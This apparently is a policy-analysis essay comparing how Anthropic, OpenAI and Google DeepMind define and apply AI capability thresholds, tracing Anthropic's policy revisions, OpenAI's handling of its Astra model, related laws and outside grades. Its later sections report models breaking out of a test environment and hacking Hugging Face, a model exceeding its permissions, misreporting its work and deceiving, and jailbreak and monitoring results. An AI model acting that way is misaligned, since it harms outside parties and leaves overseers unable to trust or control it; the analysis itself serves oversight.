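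### When the rule does not cover the case

The research on soldiers supports writing limits as precise rules with a short moral reason attached. Soldiers may take silence as permission, and specific orders leave less unsaid. The moral reason can guide people in cases the rule doesn't cover.

Suppose a company's rule forbids releasing an AI model that gives untrained people a substantial chance of producing a biological weapon. Tests show that a new model doesn't give them that chance but does enable trained biologists to make a virus much deadlier. The rule allows its release. If the rule also says that its purpose is to keep the model from helping anyone cause mass deaths, testers can see that the result matters and can cite that purpose when they object.

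Such a reason identifies the harm that a particular limit is meant to prevent, so people can compare a new case with that harm. This makes it different from the general rules in the experiments by Mulder and colleagues, which added nothing to specific rules. None of these studies gave people the same rule with and without its reason and then tested them on a case the rule didn't cover, so the advantage of giving the reason is plausible but unproven.

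Who explains the reason also matters. Junior soldiers mostly followed the example of the junior non-commissioned officers directly above them. Both armies valued instructors who had faced the dilemmas themselves, and generally rated training by military lawyers poorly. Engineers may likewise take a threshold more seriously if a respected colleague who has run the tests explains it.

A stated purpose can also give people an argument for ignoring the rule. Fighters who know why the law protects civilians may argue that villagers who feed the enemy have given up that protection. Company managers could similarly argue that a model above the threshold is harmless in practice, so the purpose of the limit is already met. A drafter can reduce this risk by letting staff use the reason to extend a limit but never to relax it. A tester who sees an unlisted danger of the same kind could then pause a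 release, but a manager who thinks the threshold is too strict would have to ask an independent decision-maker to change it.

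## How AI companies word capability thresholds

Companies that write down capability thresholds usually start from the if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky set out in 2024 in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. Under such a commitment, a company delays a model if the protections it promised for a dangerous capability are not ready. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and joined Anthropic in 2025.

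People who disagree about the danger can still agree on a conditional promise. Someone who doubts that a model will ever help an amateur make a weapon can accept the promise because they expect the company will never have to act on it, while someone who expects such a model next year gets a safeguard. The company also avoids paying for protections before it has evidence that it needs them.

A complete commitment states the danger, the capability that would create it, a test for that capability, the required safeguard, who decides, and any exceptions. Companies have found some of these parts much easier to write than others.

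### The same danger in three frameworks

Three leading companies have each set a threshold for models that could help people without expert skills make chemical or biological weapons. The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025.

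| Part of the commitment | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Chemical or biological attacks that could do catastrophic damage | More frequent chemical or biological terrorism with known agents | Severe harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Capability | Significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | "Meaningful" help to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Help to people with low to medium resources in set scenarios |
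| Test | Not fixed in advance | Chosen separately, with no pass mark in the threshold | Early-warning tests, with no pass marks in the framework |
| Safeguard | Keep or improve its present filters, access controls and security | Protections against misuse before release, and tighter security | A case that the risk is acceptable before release, and a recommended level of security |
| Decider | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
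| Exception | Promises to delay apply only in certain competitive situations | May relax requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system | Some measures may depend on what other developers do |

All three companies describe the danger and the capability in some detail, but none of their frameworks sets a test score that would trigger the safeguards. "Significant" and "meaningful" help can also be interpreted in many ways. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, objects that OpenAI's threshold could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices (100 in a million) or all of them.

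OpenAI's comparison with 2021 is useful because it gives testers a fixed starting point. If they compared each model only with the one before it, every step could seem small, much as each damaged O-ring seemed acceptable to NASA because the previous one had held. Anthropic also uses a fixed starting point in its threshold for entirely new weapons. It asks whether a team would have needed a world-leading specialist if the best AI models available were those of 2023.

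The people who make these decisions all work for the company that wants to release the model. At OpenAI, leaders can reject the safety group's advice, though a committee of the board oversees them. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of its directors, must also approve if the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the same risk anyway.

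### OpenAI's definition of critical hacking ability

OpenAI has two levels of threshold. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. A model reaches Critical for hacking if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (programs that attack flaws unknown to the software's maker) "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

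Some of these terms are easy to check, but most are not.

| Term | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|
| "functional" | Very little, since an exploit either works or fails |
| "zero-day" | Very little, since the maker can usually confirm whether it knew of the flaw |
| "all severity levels" | Whether a model that finds only the gravest flaws qualifies; read literally, it does not |
| "many" | How many systems, and how different they must be |
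| "hardened" | How good the defences must be, and how this differs from the "reasonably hardened" targets of the High level |
| "critical systems" | Whether a web browser counts, or only systems such as power grids |
| "without human intervention" | Whether people may choose the target, supply the tools or restart a failed attempt |
| "novel" | Whether a new combination of known techniques is enough |
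| "high level desired goal" | How much detail an instruction can contain before it becomes a plan |

OpenAI had to apply the definition in August 2026 to a model called Astra. It first wrote, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. By September it had concluded that Astra had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that experts had watched the model break out of a hardened browser and gain full control of a hardened operating system. On a test built from 20 recent flaws in the software that runs code inside a browser, Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

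A browser and an operating system are hardly "many" systems, and OpenAI did not mention a power grid or a hospital, so it was reading its definition broadly, on the side of caution. Its summary was also slightly looser than the original definition, since "without a person guiding each step" would allow some human help. The outcome depended on who read the definition, because a manager who wanted to release Astra quickly could have argued, without misquoting it, that the model fell short.

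The response to a Critical model sounds much firmer. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, the halt ends once OpenAI has written that standard, and OpenAI also decides whether the standard is good enough. Elsewhere the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that this phrase would fit any dangerous capability and specifies no level of assurance. In a later statement on AI policy, OpenAI said it was obliged to "slow or stop" systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, which is weaker than a halt.

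In August 2026 OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework because models were reaching the thresholds it had imagined, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised a broader approach to training and release but gave no date. No replacement seems to have appeared by early December, and in September the company was still applying the 2025 definition to Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards for each stage from research to public release. The new framework may have a similar structure, but that is a guess.

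### When AI research counts as automated

Companies also worry about models that do AI research, because such models could speed up their own improvement until people can no longer check the results. The definitions of this threshold contain more numbers, and Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten its own.

In October 2024 Anthropic set a threshold at the ability to "fully automate" the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or to accelerate AI progress dramatically. In March 2025 it split these into two levels. In version 3 of the policy, published in February 2026, the test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic (2026) explained that it meant AI progress. Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress,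 since they may also need more computers.

Under the July 2026 version, the threshold is reached if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also reached if AI progress runs at double its normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

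If capability normally grows by a factor of *g* each year, doubling the rate means growth of

*g* × *g* = *g*².

In Anthropic's example, bigger computers and better algorithms together normally bring a ninefold gain each year, so the trigger would be a roughly 81-fold gain.

The baseline has also changed. The February version set the threshold at twice the average rate of progress from 2018 to 2024. The July version requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. If that fastest rate was 1.5 times the 2018 to 2024 average, the threshold has risen from twice that average to three times.

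Anthropic also would not treat the threshold as crossed if a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress and AI doing research made up the difference. AI would have doubled what the rate would otherwise have been, but the company would not count this because the overall trend might simply continue. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The ability to "fully" replace an entry-level researcher is probably easier to test in time, because testers can give a single model a junior researcher's tasks before its release. The word "fully" makes the threshold harder to judge, since a junior researcher also notices odd results and takes on unplanned work. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

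A rate of progress looks more objective, and people could agree more easily afterwards on whether it had been reached. But it describes a whole field over many months, so testers cannot measure it by examining one model. OpenAI's equivalent threshold has two triggers. One is producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "e.g., sped up to just 4 weeks", sustained for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. After three months at that pace, the company would have built about three new generations, which would have taken 15 months in 2024. The other trigger, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", should come earlier but has no number. Google DeepMind has similar thresholds, one for replacing a whole team of Google's AI researchers at comparable cost and one for progress "substantially" faster than in the past.

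Anthropic's threshold also covers a doubling of progress that the company expects, so it can act before the doubling happens. But its test of replacing staff has moved from one junior researcher to the entire research workforce, and a great deal could go wrong between those two points. The company says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. Those would be alert thresholds, and the July text has none for automated research.

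### From promises to recommendations

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, was its most exact about testing. It required tests at least every three months and a margin for error, so that a model would trigger safeguards well before it became dangerous. In a review a year later, Anthropic found several breaches. One round of tests had finished three days late. Staff had also replaced some of the specified tasks, left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability and, in one area, not designed the tests to establish the required margin.

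Anthropic could list these breaches because the policy contained numbers and named tasks. It judged that they had posed little risk and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its own compliance. It responded largely by changing the rules it had not met. The second version extended the interval to six months, replaced the calculated margin with informal estimates, and dropped tests fixed in advance in favour of a general case that a model was far enough from the threshold. Some of these changes had reasonable grounds, since the short interval had forced staff to test often instead of testing well, and a fixed test can miss a danger that its designers did not foresee.

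Anthropic still kept its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3 no longer made that promise unconditionally. The company argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It now lists both what it plans to do regardless of its rivals and what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

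| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help for amateurs with chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its existing protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help for well-funded teams with new weapons | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | The same argument for much stronger attackers, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
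| Automated research | Ambitious security projects, records of all critical development work, tests of the models' behaviour and published reports | A strong argument that hostile states, company insiders and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

RAND, an American research institute, grades AI companies' security from 1 to 5. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by the world's best hackers, including those who work for governments.

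Under version 3, Anthropic mostly plans activities and recommends results. It could finish every security project on its list and still be unable to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, which would fall short of a recommendation but not break a promise. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation on amateurs continuously, but doesn't guarantee it.

Anthropic's policy has become more exact about disclosure. The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and show the complete text to at least 200 employees. If a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must see what was omitted and comment publicly. Outsiders can tell whether a report is late, but it is a matter of opinion whether the report contains a "strong argument", and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have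 the final say. About once a year, another outside body checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

Five versions of the policy appeared between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Most of the changes after version 3 were clarifications, and some strengthened outside scrutiny. In April the Trust gained the power to request an external review and to approve the reviewers. But two thresholds also changed, so an employee who learned them in March would have had those two wrong by August.

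### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

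The public announcement is the most valuable condition, because it would let outsiders see that OpenAI had used the clause. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gives this as one reason to welcome the clause, but expresses doubt that OpenAI would keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's. The other conditions are weaker, because OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them, and if the rival had almost no safeguards, OpenAI would need only minimal ones to be "more protective".

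The condition about overall risk can also fail when several companies rely on it. Suppose a reckless rival's model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by five percentage points, and each further model with weak safeguards adds half a point. Four companies could each decide that half a point is not a meaningful increase, but together they would add two points.

OpenAI's requirements apply unless it invokes the exception, whereas Anthropic promises to delay a model above the automated-research threshold only if it has evidence of one of two competitive situations. The first is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and Anthropic will stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, has contained the risk of catastrophe. In that case, Anthropic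 will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. People would probably most want a limit in that situation, and it was the one that worried Anthropic when it rewrote the policy. The company says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in cases the promises don't cover. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and neither promise applies when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's requirements, by contrast, should stay in place when the evidence about a rival is unclear.

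Google DeepMind has been less specific. It presents some of its protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good if other developers ignored them, and says that whether it adopts them may depend on whether others do.

### What the law requires a framework to contain

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train very large models and earn more than $500 million a year. Each developer must have a framework that describes how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using models internally. It must explain any important change to the framework within 30 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the framework.

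The law defines catastrophic harm but does not set a capability threshold. It covers foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses a much higher level of harm, with thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. If a model could help somebody kill 200 people, the death toll would therefore be high enough to count under the law but below the level of harm for which OpenAI designed its thresholds.

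In May 2026, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements. The Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of the company's own approach (OpenAI, 2026), and the *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also covers legal definitions in separate compliance documents. Having separate documents could matter in court, because a company might break its better-known voluntary policy without breaking the framework the law requires it to follow.

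A law that enforces a company's own promises also gives the company a reason to promise less. A company that writes "we will test every three months" can be in violation by the fourth month, but it almost never would be if it had written "we will test at appropriate intervals." SB 53 limits this by requiring companies to address each topic, but a vague description may be enough.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. The legislature had originally voted to forbid the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Amendments agreed with the governor removed this broad standard and brought the act close to California's. The amended act has each company write its own framework and requires faster reporting of safety incidents.

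Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. For each major risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers, usually based on capability, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. It must also describe the safeguards for each tier, leave a safety margin and estimate when its model will reach the next tier. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework three months before the code was published.

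Even in Europe, the company proposes where each tier begins and what risk is acceptable. The European Commission can challenge these proposals, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that breach the act. A company that signed the code therefore has to write measurable definitions and defend them to an outsider. Neither American law requires this to the same degree.

### Outside grades

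Outside reviewers have mostly rated the frameworks poorly. SaferAI, a French group that studies risk management, lowered Anthropic's grade in October 2024 because the second version of its policy replaced precise requirements with looser ones. In July 2025, SaferAI gave Anthropic 35 percent, OpenAI 33 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent.

That December the group's researchers published scores for twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve would have scored 52 percent, so companies could have copied much of the wording they lacked from one another. Almost no company had stated in numbers how much risk it would accept, or defined a capability at which it would pause development. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*,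 METR's survey, does list promises to halt development among the features that the policies share, but those promises depend on whether a company's safeguards are ready, which the company usually decides for itself.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, grades AI companies' overall safety work. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI that humans can no longer control.

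The graders chose their own criteria, and a stricter or more lenient group could have produced quite different numbers. The two-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in SaferAI's scores is too small to mean much. The scores also depend on what a company has written down, so a company can raise its score by publishing a fuller document without changing how it tests a model. Anthropic has since replaced the text that SaferAI graded in 2025. Its new policy would probably gain points for regular reports and outside review but lose some for making its promises to delay depend on what rivals do.

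## What AI companies did as models neared their thresholds

A company can score well for its framework and still ignore it when a profitable model reaches a threshold. Since 2025, several models have come close enough to their thresholds to show what companies do. The evidence is much like that from the hospitals that set out to reduce caesareans. In both cases there was a written document and a change in conduct, but several other things could have caused the change.

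### Two appeals in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI labs to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

No major developer is known to have paused. Google said in May, well within the six months, that it was training a new model called Gemini, and Musk launched his own AI company in July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. But he also criticised the letter, and OpenAI may not have been ready to start training.

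The 2023 letter was more concrete than most moral warnings because it specified what to stop and the minimum time to stop for. However, it did not define "more powerful", and most of the people who signed it did not run an AI laboratory. Unlike Paul Berg and his colleagues in 1974, they were not giving up their own experiments. They were asking competitors who had no agreement with each other to stop at the same time.

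The Center for AI Safety published a more general moral warning that May. In a single sentence, it said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it and went on building larger models. They broke no promise, because signing did not commit them to do or avoid anything in particular.

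Both appeals may have influenced governments more than laboratories. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in a major speech that September. Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November and asked leading companies to publish their safety policies beforehand. Anthropic published its first framework in September and OpenAI in December. General warnings may therefore have helped bring about the red lines that followed, but the only evidence is the timing. ChatGPT had already made AI a political issue, and METR was promoting such frameworks to companies that year.

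### Anthropic's third safety level

Anthropic's early policies grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons required ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic first activated these on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 was over the threshold, though it had not established that it was. Its policy required it to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise. Anyone who wanted to release the model with weaker protection therefore had to show that it was under the threshold. On the night before the Challenger launch, by contrast, Thiokol's engineers were expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

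To meet ASL-3, Anthropic built classifiers, which are separate AI models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous material. In January 2025 its researchers reported that an early version cut the success rate of automated attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. It also increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and made Claude refuse harmless requests slightly more often. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave its systems, so that a thief would need longer to copy a model.

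However, about a week before the release, just before its security standard applied, Anthropic removed the requirement to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky has said that some people had believed the company aimed to stop even skilled employees with authorised access, which he thought unrealistic in the time available.

When Anthropic published version 3 of the policy in February 2026, it said the requirement had pushed it to develop stronger safeguards and had proved feasible at reasonable cost. Karnofsky, in a more detailed account, said that reliably blocking dangerous requests takes help from many teams with other priorities, including those that handle customer complaints and those that supply Claude through other companies. The written requirement gave these teams a shared goal, and one senior official was responsible for following it up. He was much less sure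 that this goal deserved so much effort.

Both accounts come from people with a stake in the policy, and we can't observe what Anthropic would have done without it. Other companies have also built classifiers against biological weapons. Anthropic might have built its own anyway, or its policy may have influenced the others, as Anthropic believes. Still, Anthropic's protections cost money and inconvenienced customers, and the company introduced them when its policy required them. This is much better evidence of a change in conduct than a developer's stated intention.

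### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had also hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but this largely failed. The company found pre-set thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, because a model could come close to one without anyone being able to tell whether the model had crossed it.

Biology was the clearest example. Once Claude passed most of the tests Anthropic could run quickly, the company could no longer argue convincingly that the biological risk was low. But the results did not establish that the risk was high either, because a model that answers questions about viruses correctly may still be little help to an amateur working in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory to find out. The results remained ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

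An unclear threshold can therefore guide a company's own decisions without persuading a government to act. Anthropic's staff needed only a rule for what to do when they were unsure. A government deciding whether to restrict a whole industry wants evidence of danger, and a company's statement that it can no longer rule out danger is weak evidence.

Companies can also act on doubt more easily when the safeguard causes little disruption. Anthropic could add ASL-3 protections and still release its model the same day it announced them. The next levels looked far more disruptive. According to Karnofsky, people generally understood the policy to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that a model would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no way for Anthropic to be ready in time without pausing development, possibly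 for years, or restricting its models so severely that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cited RAND's view that the very highest standard of security was "currently not possible".

### The dropped promise to pause

Version 3 dropped Anthropic's general promise to pause before any model had forced the company to choose between keeping it and breaking it.

Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, was enthusiastic about the change and rejected the idea that it was a regrettable necessity. He saw the first policy as a draft that everyone should have expected the company to revise, and said it was never meant to make one developer stop while others continued. He thought one company pausing alone would probably achieve little while the evidence of danger was unclear, and might look like a false alarm. He also argued that strict promises made early can misdirect effort. Anthropic's focus on preventing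 the theft of its models, for example, may have drawn attention from duller improvements to its general security.

He also argued that when a rule seems unreasonable to the people carrying it out, they are tempted to satisfy only its letter. Bevan and Hood found this kind of gaming in English hospitals. The warning is fair, but it applies best to rules about particular tasks. A promise to stop when the risk is unacceptable seems less likely to misdirect anyone's effort, unless the company expects to misjudge the risk.

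Anthropic argued that its old policy had created a perverse incentive, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI. Declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it, and the public could have got a misleading picture of the danger.

This is an unusually direct admission that a penalty for crossing a line can distort the measurement. It also suited a company that wanted looser obligations. Removing the penalty makes honest reporting easier, but so would having somebody else do the measuring. Anthropic relied mostly on removing the penalty, with outside review of its reports in limited circumstances. It argued that wider review was not yet feasible because no well-established organisations existed to do it. Williams and Freund replied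 that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them.

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word, but the company could point to an exception that had been there from the start. The first version of its policy allowed the exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened it to cases where another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Both versions put the exception where few readers would notice it, and in the second it was in a footnote.

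The charge is therefore more justified as a complaint about the impression Anthropic gave than as a reading of the text. Many people thought the promise was binding, and the company did not correct them. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for this. When hardly anyone remembers an exception clause, a company can have a reputation for setting a firm limit and still keep most of the freedom that a vague one would allow.

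Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first and then warmed to it. They thought Anthropic had three choices once it was unwilling to fall behind: pause anyway, keep the promise and invoke the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last because invoking the exception would have tempted the company to argue that each new model added little risk. They had never expected Anthropic to pause. But they thought it could have made more promises that didn't depend on its rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for releasing the most capable models.

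They also identified a real loss in relying on a report instead of a promise to pause. A company that has promised to pause attracts scrutiny if it carries on, and a pause would be a believable sign of danger because it is costly. A company that reports an unacceptable risk and then justifies a release anyway would probably attract less attention.

Anthropic's record resembles the history of the 14-day limit on embryo research. The company obeyed its limit while the burden was manageable, and changed it when the next step threatened to stop the work. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections and retreated only from promises about the future.

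### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out the Critical level for hacking in its Astra model. The next day, it said it was pausing internal work with Astra wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

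This was milder than the halt the framework requires for a Critical model. OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new controls, and by 18 August some Astra training and testing was running under them. It could defend this by saying that it had not yet found the model to be Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in a single post that Astra was Critical, which should have triggered a halt, and that its safeguards were good enough for release, which would have ended the halt.

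The precaution was still real. Like Anthropic, the company acted because it had doubts, three and a half weeks before it was sure. Waiting for certainty would have left Astra under weaker controls throughout August.

Customers began to get the model, by then called GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), it went first to a limited set of organisations in an OpenAI access programme, with paying ChatGPT users and software developers to follow within days. OpenAI set further terms:

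- Only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work at first. A programme for people who defend computer systems would widen that access later.
- The model would refuse a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considered risky.
- Monitors would check the model's reasoning and actions and could stop a task. ChatGPT users might then have to approve the next step, while tasks run through the developer interface would simply end.

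In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests disguised to get past its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for the company's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters might have caught some of the requests Astra didn't refuse. OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently" reduced the risk, and it didn't need anyone outside the company to agree.

### The threshold and the breach

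OpenAI had another reason to be careful that summer. In July its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that they also broke into four other services. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's most dramatic step was a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results). The pause became public only on 18 August, when most readers already associated OpenAI's caution with Astra.

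OpenAI's posts make it possible to separate some of the causes.

| What OpenAI did | When | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped research runs from using its leading models where they could execute code or reach the internet | Immediately after the breach | The breach |
| Paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks | After the breach | Mainly the breach |
| Held back its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Both, along with signs of misbehaviour in newer models |
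| Monitored every use of Astra with tools, beyond training and testing | After 7 August | The threshold |
| Applied its strictest security to all work with Astra | After 7 August | The threshold |
| Restricted customers' access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities | From release | The threshold |

The two-week pause is thus poor evidence that a written threshold changes behaviour. OpenAI said it had paused after the breach to strengthen its systems. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's technical staff had said at a security conference, before the Astra announcement that same week, that they were slowing down tests while they improved security. The threshold seems to have had a narrower effect. It led OpenAI to treat one model more strictly and shaped the terms on which customers could use it.

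Even this division is uncertain, because the breach may have made the threshold more effective. OpenAI had just caused an embarrassing break-in, so it had strong reason to interpret its hacking threshold broadly. It told reporters that the measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, but saying otherwise would have been awkward.

The breach also exposes a weakness in where OpenAI had set the limit. Astra was the first model the company placed at the Critical level, so the models that attacked Hugging Face had harmed outsiders without reaching the level at which the framework required safeguards during development. The damage fell far short of the catastrophic harm the framework was designed to prevent, but a lower alert threshold for internal testing might have led OpenAI to isolate those models sooner.

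OpenAI said the changes caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models being watched. Legitimate users could also expect interruptions, even in work unrelated to hacking. The delay to Astra is hard to estimate because OpenAI's announcements did not include the model's original planned release date.

OpenAI and Anthropic were each preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might punish either a delay or another break-in. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) listed several senior safety staff who had recently left OpenAI, and quoted Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom. He thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but also that more researchers would have left if it had not paused.

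### Restraint without a threshold

Anthropic's models had also got into outside systems during testing, after staff accidentally gave them internet access, but Anthropic did not pause. In mid-August it published a 186-page report saying that its most capable models did not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards described there. OpenAI, which did pause, had a threshold for hacking in its framework, while Anthropic had none. The comparison is imperfect evidence that the threshold led to the pause, because OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed environment and Anthropic may have been right that its safeguards were better.

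In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its model Mythos to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking, and in June it released a safer version to the public. Version 3 of its policy has no category for hacking, and earlier versions only promised to keep assessing the ability. Anthropic therefore held back a valuable product without a capability threshold requiring it to. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) noted that OpenAI's later limited release of Astra echoed that decision, so OpenAI may have copied a rival's practice as much as it followed its own framework.

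OpenAI later cancelled a release, again not because of a capability threshold. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its instructions and permissions and for telling users what work it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor.

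These are alignment faults, meaning the model does not behave as its developers intend, and the Preparedness Framework's capability thresholds do not cover them. Jain spoke of an "extremely high bar" for models that reach users. OpenAI may have had exact internal pass marks, but the public saw only a general standard. OpenAI cancelled a flagship product on the basis of that standard, a few days before the month it was due to launch.

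The case is evidence against the view that only a published number can stop a release. But stopping was easier because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so OpenAI gave up an improvement rather than its place in the market, and a further version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A model that exceeds its permissions and misreports its work is also a worse product, because businesses won't pay for an agent they cannot trust with their files. A company has less commercial reason to hold back a model that helps terrorists, since that model could still serve honest customers well.

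In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist at City St George's, University of London, compared the decision to a carmaker withholding a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight, because outsiders could not tell how OpenAI had reached it. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not remove the underlying fault. This warning also applies to Astra's best result, on a test OpenAI built from the Hugging Face breach. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack forbidden targets 56 percent of the time and Astra never did, but Astra's result may not carry over to situations that OpenAI did not think of.

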